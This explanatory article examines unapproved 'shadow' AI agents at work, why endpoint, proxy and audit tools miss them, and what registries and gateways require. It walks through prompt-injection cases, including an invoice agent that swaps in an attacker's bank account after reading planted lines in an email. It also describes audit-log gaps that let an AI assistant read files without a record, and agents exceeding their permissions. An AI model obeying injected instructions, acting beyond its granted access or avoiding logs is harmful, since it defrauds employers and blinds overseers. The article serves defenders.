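# AI agents that security teams cannot see: finding them, and what central registries and gateways require

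## Shadow IT, AI agents and the security team's tools

Shadow IT is hardware, software or online services that people use for work without the IT department's approval. Its newest form is the shadow agent, an AI agent used for work that the security or IT team has not approved or does not know about. An AI agent is software in which a language model, working in a loop, chooses actions that other programs carry out, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending an email. Shadow agents read company data and act in company systems, and the security team has to find them before it can control them.

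Whether a tool is approved and whether the organisation knows about it are separate questions. *Shadow IT*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 guidance, defines shadow IT as assets unknown to the organisation. A tool that the IT department has noticed but never approved would therefore not count. In information systems research, *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) similarly uses "shadow IT" for systems that a business unit runs covertly and "business-managed IT" for those it runs openly. By that definition, a covert system stops being shadow IT once the IT department finds it, even if the system itself does not change.

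### Why people go around the IT department

Employees use shadow IT mostly because they have work to do and the official route is slow or does not get them what they need. Of the 107 publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 41% cited official systems that did not do what staff needed, and 41% cited poor mutual understanding between the IT department and business units. Slow responses from IT appeared in 21%, as did the growing ease of getting technology without help, especially cloud services. These percentages count how often researchers discuss a cause, so they are only a loose guide to how much shadow IT it produces. Many employees do not know they are breaking a rule. In one study in the review, 80% of those who violated IT standards were unaware of it. The NCSC describes malicious intent as rare and lists ordinary reasons such as too little storage space or no approved tool for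 video calls.

Shadow IT goes back at least to the first office computers. In late 1981, Bank of America employees began buying personal computers, which the data-processing budget did not cover, and claiming them as office supplies. The purchasing department noticed the following summer, and the bank then set aside money for small computers and chose a standard model. Cloud software later made unapproved tools cheaper to get and harder to notice. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, reports that the pandemic changed the motive for using such tools from convenience to keeping the business running. A much-repeated forecast is that 75% of employees will acquire or build technology out of IT's sight by 2027, up from 41% in 2022. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) attributes this forecast to a press report of a prediction by the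 analyst firm Gartner.

Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI in 2023 because some of them had put confidential source code into a public chatbot, according to Canale and Soulis. In September 2026 the NCSC warned about shadow AI, its name for AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems. The NCSC expected the problem to persist because staff adopt new services faster than employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

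### How an agent works

Canale and Soulis define an agent as a program that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. This definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines that an analyst wrote.

Suppose a sales analyst tells an agent to find the customers whose contracts end this quarter and send each one a renewal offer. The agent program sends the model this instruction, along with a list and description of the available tools. The model can only produce output, so it cannot open the customer database itself. Instead, it returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a database search for contracts ending before a certain date. The agent program runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back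 to the model. The model may then return further tool calls to get a contract file, then look up last year's price, then send an email. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary answer instead of another tool call.

The analyst never mentioned a discount, so if the emails offer 15% off, the model generated that figure partway through the loop and might generate a different one tomorrow. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom point out in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

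Many agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it in November 2024 as a replacement for the custom connector that developers had to write for every new data source. In the MCP documentation, the application that contains the agent is the host, and the program that offers tools or data is the MCP server. The host opens a separate connection to each server. A server can be a remote service or a small program on the analyst's laptop, where it runs with the permissions of the analyst's account. The full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the context it needs. The server in front of the customer database therefore gets the search request but would not normally get the instruction that led to it.

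The agent also needs access to accounts and services, usually through an access token, a digital credential that lets software use them without a password. When the analyst connects the agent to the company's mail service and clicks "allow", the mail service issues a token, which the agent then attaches to every request. The mail service accepts the requests until the token expires or somebody revokes it, even when the analyst is away. This is called delegated access, because the agent acts with permissions that belong to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal such tokens and keys when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

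### What separates an agent from a chatbot or an unapproved app

With a chatbot, a person reads the answer and decides what to do, so the main worry is the data that goes in. An agent carries out the next step itself, so the worry extends to everything its user's permissions allow. An attacker who takes over the agent gets those permissions too.

An ordinary unapproved app also has permissions, but it does what its developers programmed, whereas an agent's next action depends on what it has just read. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox, reads a phishing email containing hidden instructions, follows them and downloads malware. This attack is called prompt injection. A security review of the agent at installation would not have found the email, because it arrived later.

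Agents can also make more software. They write scripts, schedule automations, install packages and set up MCP servers, and nobody has approved any of these either. Some of the products call a language model in turn and can produce still more. Canale and Soulis put this into a simple model. Let φ be the share of unapproved tools that are themselves agentic, σ the number of new tools each of those creates in a month, and δ the share of all unapproved tools that the organisation retires, or people abandon, in a month. The stock grows exponentially once

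σφ > δ.

If, to use invented figures, a fifth of the tools are agentic (φ = 0.2) and each of these creates one new tool every two months (σ = 0.5 per month), then σφ is 0.1, and a tenth of all tools must disappear every month to stop the compounding. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and do not claim that any real organisation is past the threshold. The useful part is δ, the rate at which tools disappear, because an organisation can deliberately retire only the tools it has found.

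### The instruments a security team already has

Few teams start from nothing. The usual equipment is:

- Endpoint detection: software on each endpoint (a laptop, desktop or server) that records which programs start, what they do and what they connect to, and raises an alarm when the pattern resembles an attack.
- Software inventory: a list of the programs installed on each device, which management software compiles from the device's own records.
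- Web proxy and cloud access broker: the proxy relays and logs employees' web traffic, and the broker compares such logs with a catalogue of known cloud services to show which ones staff use.
- Data-loss prevention: software that inspects outgoing emails, uploads and copied files for sensitive content, such as card numbers, and can block them.
- Identity provider logs: records from the company's central login service of who signed in, to which application, and which permissions people granted to software.
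- SIEM (security information and event management): the central log system, which gathers the records of all the others so that analysts can search them and set alerts.

Most of these products predate agents, and their makers designed them around devices, accounts, connections and files.

### Existence, reach and decisions

When a security team says "We can't see our agents", it can mean three things. The team may not know that an agent exists. It may not know which data and systems the agent can reach through its tokens and tools. Or it may not know which tool call the agent is about to make, and why.

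The sales analyst's agent could go unnoticed in all three respects. Nobody in security knows that it is running (existence). Its token gives it access to the whole customer database and the analyst's mailbox, far more than it needs to write renewal letters (reach). It is offering a 15% discount to a customer who would have renewed at full price (decisions).

A security team can know about an agent's existence, reach or decisions without knowing about the other two. The identity provider's log may show that an unfamiliar application has access to a mailbox, which reveals part of its reach, while nobody realises that the application is an agent. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation knows that its agent exists but has lost track of its reach and cannot see its decisions. The organisation openly deploys a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems,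 email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

Decisions are the hardest of the three to follow, partly because of speed. The same agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that operators cannot always see when a sub-agent starts.

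### Three measures of visibility

Discussions of remedies usually start with the paper *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how, and assesses three ways to get it.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output or request that shows an agent is involved. On a request to another program, it can be just an extra line in the header. It may reveal only that some agent sent the request, or it may identify the particular agent. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" to the identifier, with facts such as who the user is, which tools the agent can use, what permissions and goals it has, and how the underlying model performed in tests. The identifier alone helps a security team learn that an agent exists, and the card also helps them see what it can reach.

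Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or stops what breaks a rule. Software has to do most of this because agents act quickly. It works best where the rule is clear, such as a ban on a certain tool or a cap on spending, because decisions must be immediate. Nobody has to keep the data afterwards, which matters to businesses that worry about confidentiality.

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later. Some contain only brief summaries, while others record every step. A trace is a record that links the entries for one task, from the instruction through each model response and tool call to the result. Logs show an agent's earlier decisions and can reveal patterns that nobody anticipated when writing rules, but following its current decisions requires monitoring.

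Chan and colleagues had governments and the public in mind as much as employers, and they do not call for immediate adoption. They build the measures mainly around the deployer, the company that runs an agent or its model, serves it to users, and can see every input and output. For shadow agents, this leaves the information with a company other than the employer. When an employee uses a commercial agent, its vendor can keep the logs, but the employer may have no contract with that vendor. When the employee runs a downloaded model on a laptop, there is no deployer.

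For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. An employer is well placed to do this because many of the tools its employees' agents use are its own databases, file stores and mail system. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get around this by skipping the interface meant for software and clicking through the web page as a person would.

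### What a registry and a gateway do

A registry is an organisation's maintained list of its agents, with each one's owner, identity, permissions and status. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key not listed in it. This comparison depends on discovery, the search for agents already in use, declared or not, because without discovery the registry lists only the agents that their owners declared.

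A gateway is software that agents' requests must pass through. It checks and logs each request, then allows or refuses it. The agencies want identity and permission verified centrally for every request. In another of their scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission checks made when it started up, and an attacker who has compromised one of its components uses those old approvals to reach sensitive account functions. Checking permission at each request would give the organisation a chance to refuse the attacker's requests.

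The gateway looks up each sender's permissions in the registry, and the registry has little effect unless something blocks unlisted agents. The three kinds of visibility are split between them. The registry records what the organisation knows about agents' existence and reach, and the gateway shows their decisions as they become tool calls. The agencies recommend using both, but their guidance includes no trial of how well this works.

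Coverage is the share of agents, or of their actions, that a control reaches. Suppose discovery finds 200 agents, and the registry lists 150 of them while the gateway carries traffic from 90. Coverage is then 75% for the registry and 45% for the gateway. The gateway figure may be too high, since an agent can send some of its requests through the gateway and others around it. Both percentages are also based only on the 200 agents found, and nobody knows how many the search missed.

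## Why existing logs and monitors miss what agents decide

An undiscovered agent still leaves entries in the company's logs, but security teams overlook them because they look like the entries the agent's user normally leaves.

### An invoice agent and a false email

Suppose an accounts analyst has built an agent to handle supplier invoices. It is a Python script of a few dozen lines that runs on her laptop at 9:10 every morning. It reads new invoices in her mailbox with an access token she granted it, looks up each supplier in the finance database and updates the payment records. It accesses the database with a key she copied from her reporting spreadsheet. An outside company's language model chooses the steps, and she pays for the model through a personal account. The security team doesn't know the agent exists.

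An invoice for £18,400 arrives in the mailbox and appears to come from a regular supplier. An attacker has added a few lines below the payment terms, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account number must go on file before anyone records the invoice.

The script sends the model this email with the analyst's standing instruction to record the day's invoices. The model returns a tool call to look up the supplier, and the script runs the query and sends back the result. Next, the model returns a tool call that replaces the supplier's account number with the one in the email, and the script carries it out. A third call records the amount due. The model then returns the message "1 invoice recorded", and the script exits after 40 seconds. On Friday the company's weekly payment run sends £18,400 to the attacker.

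Several systems held a piece of the story:

| System | Entry | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Seven weeks earlier, the analyst allowed an application called "invoice helper" to read her mail | Staff often connect applications to their mail |
| Mail service | Her account opened four messages through that application | She reads invoices every morning |
| Endpoint detection | Python started under her account and opened encrypted connections | She also uses Python for monthly reports |
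| Web proxy | Her laptop exchanged a few kilobytes with a model provider | Approved tools use the same provider |
| Finance database | Her key read a supplier record, changed its account number and entered an invoice | Updating supplier records is her job |
| Data-loss prevention | None | No suspicious email, upload or copied file |
| SIEM | All the entries above, in order of time | No alert rule matches |

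Every entry is accurate, but none shows that a model chose to change the account number, or why. When the real supplier asks about the missing payment, an investigator will probably find the email and the database change and conclude that the analyst fell for a common invoice fraud. The company may well retrain her and leave the agent running. The timing is a clue, since few people could read an invoice and update a database within seconds, but only someone who compares the two logs would notice it.

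### Delegated access hides who acted

The mail service treats any request carrying the analyst's token as hers, and the database does the same with the key. The database entry would be identical whether the new account number came from the analyst, an agent following her instructions, or an agent following an attacker's. This attribution problem can leave the analyst blamed for a change she never saw, and it can let dishonest employees blame an agent for their own actions.

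The token is slightly more informative than the key, which identifies only the account the company issued it to. The token belongs to a named application, so the mail log at least shows that a program was involved, although the analyst picked the name.

*Shadow AI Agents* (Borah, 2026), written for the security vendor Akto, points out that employees often do not realise how much access their agents have. The invoice agent only had to enter amounts and due dates, but it could also change bank details because it had the same access as the analyst.

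Software that looks for unusual behaviour also has trouble here, because it compares an account's activity with that account's history. After seven weeks, that history includes the agent's morning run, so the run doesn't stand out.

Attribution is easier when one company runs both the agent and the system it acts on. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that when Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, opens a file for a user, the audit log gets a "CopilotInteraction" record instead of the usual entry for a person opening a file. Microsoft can tell the two apart because the request comes from its own assistant. A finance database that receives a copied key cannot tell whether an agent or a person is using it, which is a reason to give each agent its own identity.

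### Logs record the action without the instruction

The finance database recorded that an account number changed, when it changed and whose key was used to change it. The reason for the change was in the email, the analyst's standing instruction and the model's response. The script held all three in memory, which the laptop cleared when the script exited. The model provider may hold a copy, but the company has no access to the analyst's personal account.

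A company account does not necessarily give a security team access to an agent's prompts and responses. Anthropic's Compliance API lets customers retrieve records of their use. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, it supplies no prompts or responses for Claude Platform, the service Anthropic sells to give programs direct access to its models. A company that wants that text has to make its own programs save it.

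Commercial assistants often store actions and conversations separately. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Copilot audit record lists the user, the agent and each file or email that Copilot accessed, and shows whether Copilot read, created or modified it. The record includes message identifiers but not the text of the conversation, which is stored in the user's mailbox, where investigators can search for it. Exports of Claude's audit logs likewise include chat identifiers but not titles or content, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*.

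This separation keeps employees' conversations away from everyone who can read the audit log. It also prevents an alert rule that runs on the audit log alone from comparing what a person asked for with what the agent did. However, Microsoft's record includes a flag for prompt injection in a file that Copilot accessed, which helps if Microsoft's detector recognises the attack.

### Encryption and shared addresses hide the model traffic

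The exchange between the script and the model would explain why the account number changed, and it crosses the company's network when the analyst is in the office. But encryption hides its content, and even the destination can be unclear. Canale and Soulis note that many model providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers and addresses they share with unrelated websites. An agent can also reach a model through a reseller or a relay with an unfamiliar name. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, also hides the name of the requested server, although according to its specification, address lookups or the address itself can still reveal the name. If the model runs on the laptop, the exchange produces no outside traffic.

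Even if the proxy identifies the provider, it cannot determine which program opened the connection, so the invoice agent and an approved writing assistant look alike. Some companies have their proxies decrypt traffic, which would expose both the email and the model's tool call. But a person or program would still have to notice one wrong account number among all the day's exchanges with models.

Encrypted traffic leaks information through the size and timing of its packets. Canale and Soulis cite an experiment in which researchers reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses and inferred the topic of 53%. In another, researchers identified which agent had produced a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (a score of 1 would mean no missed or false identifications). Such methods need a recording point on the network and separate training for different agents and providers. They produce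 a probability and do not identify the program or the user.

Endpoint detection shows more because it ties each connection to a program. On the workstation Canale and Soulis examined, a commercial coding agent left six kinds of evidence, including installation records and a history folder. A home-made Python agent left two: a connection to the model provider and a command shell it had started. The invoice agent leaves only the connection, because its script reads the mail and queries the database without starting a shell. An ordinary script that calls another online service can behave the same way.

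### Short tasks end before the next check

Some instruments look only at intervals. Software inventories refresh every few hours, and a scanner that looks for running agents might run once an hour. If a task lasts *d* seconds and a near-instant scan takes place every *T* seconds, the chance that a scan catches the task is

*d*/*T*,

provided that the timing of the two is unrelated. For the invoice agent this is 40/3,600, or about 1.1%. Over 20 working days, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − (1 − 0.011)²⁰, or roughly 20%. With fixed timetables it can be zero, since a scan on the hour never meets a script that starts at 9:10 and finishes within a minute.

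Continuous recording avoids this problem. Sysmon, a logging tool for Windows, can record every program start, network connection and address lookup as it happens. It would record the invoice agent's 40 seconds of activity, but it would also produce far more data to store and search. The security team would still have to work out what a short burst of connections from Python meant.

### Sub-agents break the chain

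Suppose the analyst improves her script by splitting it into two agents, one that reads and summarises the invoices and one that updates the database. Only the first agent now receives the attacker's email. The second receives an instruction to enter an amount and replace an account number, with no sign that half of it came from the attacker. A complete log of the second agent would show it following the first agent's instruction.

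To trace the change back to the email, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both agents' records. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, attaches the same identifier to every event that a single prompt triggers, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The analyst's script has no such identifier unless she adds one, and she has no reason to think of doing so.

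### Data-loss tools look for people copying things

Data-loss prevention suited the first wave of workplace AI, when employees pasted text into a web page. Borah argues that it is not enough for agents, which change data as well as expose it.

The invoice agent sends sensitive data outside the company, because every invoice goes to the model provider. But the script sends it over its own connection, and a product that watches only browsers and mail programs does not inspect that traffic. A product that did inspect it might recognise a bank account number, but it would also find one in every legitimate invoice. The harmful step changed one field in an internal database and sent no data outside the company.

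### What each instrument can show

For an agent like the analyst's, the usual instruments give roughly this view:

| Instrument | Existence | Reach | Current decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection | Partly: a program and its connections, which may belong to an ordinary script | Partly: the services it contacts, but not what its permissions allow | No |
| Software inventory | No: the script has no installer | No | No |
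| Web proxy and cloud access broker | Partly: traffic to a model provider, if it passes through the proxy | No | Only if the proxy decrypts the traffic and something interprets it |
| Data-loss prevention | No | No | No |
| Identity provider logs | Partly: an application with mail access, under a name the analyst chose | Partly: the mail token's permissions, but not the copied database key | No |
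| Mail and database logs | Partly: a named application in the mail log, only the analyst's account in the database | Partly: what the agent has used so far | No: only the result, afterwards |
| SIEM | Whatever the other instruments supply | The same | The same |
| Model supplier's audit log | Only if the agent uses a company account | Partly, depending on the product | Usually only afterwards |

The existence column broadly agrees with a comparison by Canale and Soulis. In their comparison, software inventories miss agents that are not products, while proxies and continuous endpoint records detect them partly or under certain conditions. The comparison is based on how these tools work in principle, not on measured performance.

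### Agents that run in a supplier's cloud

The laptop would have recorded even less if the agent had run on its supplier's servers. OpenAI launched Dots, a line of always-on personal agents, in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works through the apps that its user connects. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that more than 4,000 apps are available and that users can message their dot from Slack or Teams. Canale and Soulis exclude cloud-run agents from their detector's scope because these agents leave no footprint on the endpoint.

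Suppose the analyst connects a dot to her work mail and to an online accounting service. Endpoint detection has no agent process to record, and the software inventory has no program to list. The proxy shows at most that she visited ChatGPT, and it shows nothing while the dot works through the night. The best evidence is the identity provider's log, which can show that she approved the dot's access to her mail. The mail and accounting services also log the dot's requests, which come from outside servers instead of her laptop. These records show that something has access and part of what it can reach, but its decisions take place on a machine that the company does not own and cannot inspect. Muse raises the same problem whenever someone connects it to a work account.

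The employer's options depend on whose account the dot uses. From 18 November 2026, dots were available by default in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The employer is OpenAI's customer in those workspaces and can manage the feature. In December, dots also came to Plus, a subscription that employees can buy for themselves, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The employer has no administrator's view of an account that an employee buys this way. The user also sets what the dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

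Borah wrote in May 2026 that agents in personal accounts could not read corporate systems directly and would work on whatever employees had already copied to their machines. But a personal agent with a token for work mail can read that mail directly. Companies can require an administrator's approval before staff connect outside apps, but this protects only the systems where the company controls those connections.

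Claude Cowork can run in the cloud or on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, cloud sessions are on by default for the Team plan and off by default for the Enterprise plan, and the customer's endpoint detection does not reach them. When the agent uses a browser, however, the traffic comes from the user's computer, even if the user is steering the session from a phone. A website's log would then point to that computer even though the user was somewhere else.

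In a local session, Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Endpoint software on the laptop does not normally detect the programs running there. Anthropic lets companies install their endpoint sensor inside the virtual machine, though this feature is still in beta on macOS and Windows.

### Gaps in Microsoft's audit logs

When a company buys an agent, the supplier's audit log should record much of what other monitoring tools miss. But outside testers have found events missing from such logs, including some listed in the supplier's documentation.

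In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording it in the audit log. Asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to cause this, so a departing employee could have read confidential documents without leaving a record. It also happened by accident, which is how Korman found it. According to Pistachio, another researcher had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the same request on the fixed version left the file in the audit record. Logs from before the fix may still be incomplete, and they don't distinguish a missing entry from a file that nobody opened.

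A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, a report from the monitoring company Datadog, describes changing an agent's settings, waiting 24 hours and comparing the log with Microsoft's list of recorded events. Four kinds of event were missing:

- changing how users must sign in to the agent
- changing the settings for its detailed activity log
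- sharing it with other people
- publishing a new version

An attacker who could edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off the detailed log, published the result and then extracted the agent's data as an anonymous visitor, without creating an audit record. Microsoft had fixed all four logging gaps by October 2025. In November, Datadog found that the first two events were missing from the logs again. One later reappeared intermittently, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Knowles reported that month that neither event was being logged consistently.

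Microsoft announced that from late 2025 the audit log would record administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as deploying or removing one. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) tested this in February and found entries only for agents built in Copilot Studio.

Microsoft's documentation describes other limits. In June 2026, it stated that activity from Copilot Cowork appeared in Microsoft's activity explorer but not in its dashboard of apps and agents or on its AI observability page. Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's agent for longer tasks and is separate from Anthropic's Cowork. A team that watches only the dashboard would miss its activity. Microsoft also creates audit records for other companies' AI applications only when the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing.

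### Gaps in Claude Cowork's records

In late March 2026, while Claude Cowork was a research preview, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Conversation histories stayed on users' computers, and administrators could not export them centrally. Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

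Some records were available even then through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for exporting events from software to monitoring systems. Anthropic later added events for tool calls, files read or changed, and whether a person or an automatic setting had approved each action, according to its *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. By August 2026 it had also extended the Compliance API to Cowork and to its coding agent, Claude Code, in beta for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single record for each session, containing prompts, responses and tool activity.

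This closed most of the original gap for Enterprise customers, if the organisation's primary owner turns on the Compliance API. The beta did not cover Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Team customers can use Cowork but not the Compliance API, so they depend on the event stream, which Anthropic says does not replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

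The event stream exports nothing until an administrator sets it up, and current versions leave out prompt text, responses and tool inputs by default. Administrators can add that content for sessions that start in the desktop app but, according to Anthropic, not for scheduled cloud tasks or sessions that start on the web or a phone.

If the analyst had set up her invoice routine as a scheduled Cowork task in the cloud, the event stream would record the successful tool call but not the new account number. With the Compliance API turned on, the security team should be able to retrieve the transcript and find the attacker's lines in it. They would have to do so before Friday's payment run to save the £18,400.

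## How many agents go unseen, and what has followed

Most published figures on shadow agents come from surveys of security staff. The most quoted is from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), which surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. In that survey, 82% of respondents said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 65% reported at least one incident involving an agent.

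The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit association. Token Security, which sells software that discovers agents and controls their access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. A few months earlier, the Alliance had run a similar survey for Zenity, another seller of agent security, and published the results as *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

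| | Survey for Token Security | Survey for Zenity |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2026 | September and November 2025 |
| Respondents | 418 IT and security professionals | 445 IT and security professionals |
| Unknown or unapproved agents | 82% discovered some in the past year | 54% report having between 1 and 100 |
| Incident in the past year | 65% | 47% |
| Confidence | 68% highly confident in their visibility into agents | 16% highly confident that they can detect threats specific to agents |

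### Can 68% and 82% both be true?

The Cloud Security Alliance argues that the 82% contradicts the 68%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 50% of respondents (68 + 82 − 100) were confident in their visibility and had also found an agent they had missed.

Those respondents could still be right. A company that knows of 400 agents and finds three more in an audit is part of the 82%, yet before the audit it already knew of more than 99% of the agents now on its list. The audit may be the reason for its confidence, since it reported its confidence as of January and could have found the agents at any time in the preceding year. The 18% who found nothing include every company that never looked, so a careless security team can score better on this question than a diligent one.

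The survey could not measure how many enterprises have unknown agents, because respondents cannot report agents they don't know about. The press release's headline is that 82% "have" them, but that figure is the share of companies that had already discovered such agents. The share with agents still undiscovered could be higher or lower.

There are still reasons to distrust the 68% figure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that monitoring was periodic at 59% of organisations, which is poorly suited to agents that run for 40 seconds. Only 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents.

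Osterman Research asked 750 enterprise leaders more directly about blind spots in a survey for AvePoint, which sells software for managing and governing company data. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The figure for unsanctioned AI tools in general was 17.6%, up from 6.3% a year earlier. Visibility may have worsened that quickly, or more people may have realised how little they could see.

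### What counted as an agent or an incident

The Token Security survey covered workflows as well as agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered at least one "AI agent or workflow" that was new to security or IT. Some may have counted workflows that involve no language model, such as a rule that copies every incoming invoice into a folder. Such rules are common in internal automation or scripting environments, where 51% said unknown agents had emerged. Language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins, were named by 47%.

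Respondents to a survey for Strata, an identity-management company, had similar trouble. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase*, 58% estimated that they had 1 to 100 agents. For the following year, 39% expected 1 to 100 and 31% expected 101 to 500. The Alliance said these answers show confusion about what an autonomous agent is. If 2,000 employees use the same assistant, one respondent may count one agent, another 2,000, and a third none because the assistant waits for instructions.

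The term "incident" is just as loose. The 65% in the Token Security survey and the 47% in the Zenity survey are 18 points apart, although the same association questioned the same kind of people within a few months. Random samples of this size would give each figure a margin of error of about five points, too little to explain the gap. Incidents may have become more common, but the two twelve-month periods mostly overlap. Different wording probably explains part of the gap. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* describes incidents involving an agent "or autonomous workflow", whereas the published Zenity result mentions only agents.

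Respondents to the Token Security survey reported that incidents had led to data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial loss (35%). These percentages appear to cover only organisations that had an incident. If so, about 40% of the whole sample had data exposed. Nobody reported an incident without material impact, which is surprising because security teams also deal with false alarms and near misses. Respondents may have counted only damaging events as incidents, which would partly explain this result.

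The Zenity survey also found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and only 8% of respondents said that this never happens. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, inferred from the 8% figure that such violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but the other respondents may have seen a single violation or may not know whether any occurred.

### Who answered and who paid

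Token Security and Zenity each paid for their surveys and wrote the questions jointly with the Cloud Security Alliance, whose analysts interpreted the answers. Strata's survey concerned identity management for agents, which Strata sells. The Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) covered the same subject and was produced with Aembit, which sells access management for software. Sponsorship does not make the percentages false, but sponsors help decide which questions get asked, and a company that sells agent discovery has an obvious interest in asking whether customers have found anything unexpected.

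Press releases about these surveys give the sample size but seldom the response rate, so the choice of respondents gets less scrutiny than it should. People choose whether to fill in an online questionnaire about agent security, and those who have just dealt with an agent incident have more reason to do so. The respondents also work in IT and security, and they are reporting on shadow agents that belong to other employees, many of whom conceal their AI use.

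### Counts from machines and code

Data from scanning software does not depend on anyone's memory or definition of an incident. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, 43% ran two or more AI coding environments, and 37% ran three or more. Of the developers with MCP servers, one in seven had a security finding in their setup, and one in twelve had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical.

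This is better evidence of adoption than a questionnaire, but it covers software developers, who are among the people most likely to install these tools. Snyk sells security for software development, and the sample included early adopters of one of its products. An MCP server is also not an agent, and having one installed doesn't mean the employer disapproves of it.

Snyk writes that MCP servers "may be installed" on developers' machines outside the central inventory. Canale and Soulis cite Snyk for a stronger claim, that the servers "were found" there. Snyk describes a risk in that passage and reports no comparison between its scans and any company's inventory.

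Canale and Soulis also cite Snyk for the statement that security programmes see roughly a third of their organisation's real AI footprint. The source is Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), which covers about 1.39 million code repositories belonging to Snyk's customers. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind it. Snyk counted an average of 0.080 AI models per repository. When it added agent frameworks, MCP servers, datasets and other AI components, the average rose to 0.241. The famous third is

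0.080 / 0.241 ≈ 0.33.

That is the ratio of models to all AI components. It would describe what security teams see only if every team listed its models and nothing else. Manoj Nair, Snyk's technology chief, says the security leaders he talks to can name their approved models but rarely what invokes them. He may well be right, but this is his impression from conversations, and the scans did not test it.

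A more useful figure from the same data is that 1,004 of 3,044 customer accounts (33%) had an agent framework, an MCP server or both in their code. The first edition of the study put this share at 28.4%, but it covered just over 500 environments, so part of the rise may come from the change in sample. Snyk adds that the share of organisations with both components "nearly doubled" in six months. By its own numbers, that share rose by about 60%, from about 10% (36% of 28.4%) to about 17% (505 of 3,044 accounts).

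Code repositories mostly reveal agents that a company's developers are building, many of them with full approval. The accounts analyst's invoice script would not appear unless she had put it in a repository that Snyk scans. A personal agent that runs in its supplier's cloud would not appear either.

Canale and Soulis cite a study estimating that between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects used coding agents. Snyk's 33% is roughly similar, but it measures the share of companies with agent components in their code. Neither study measured whether anyone had approved the agents.

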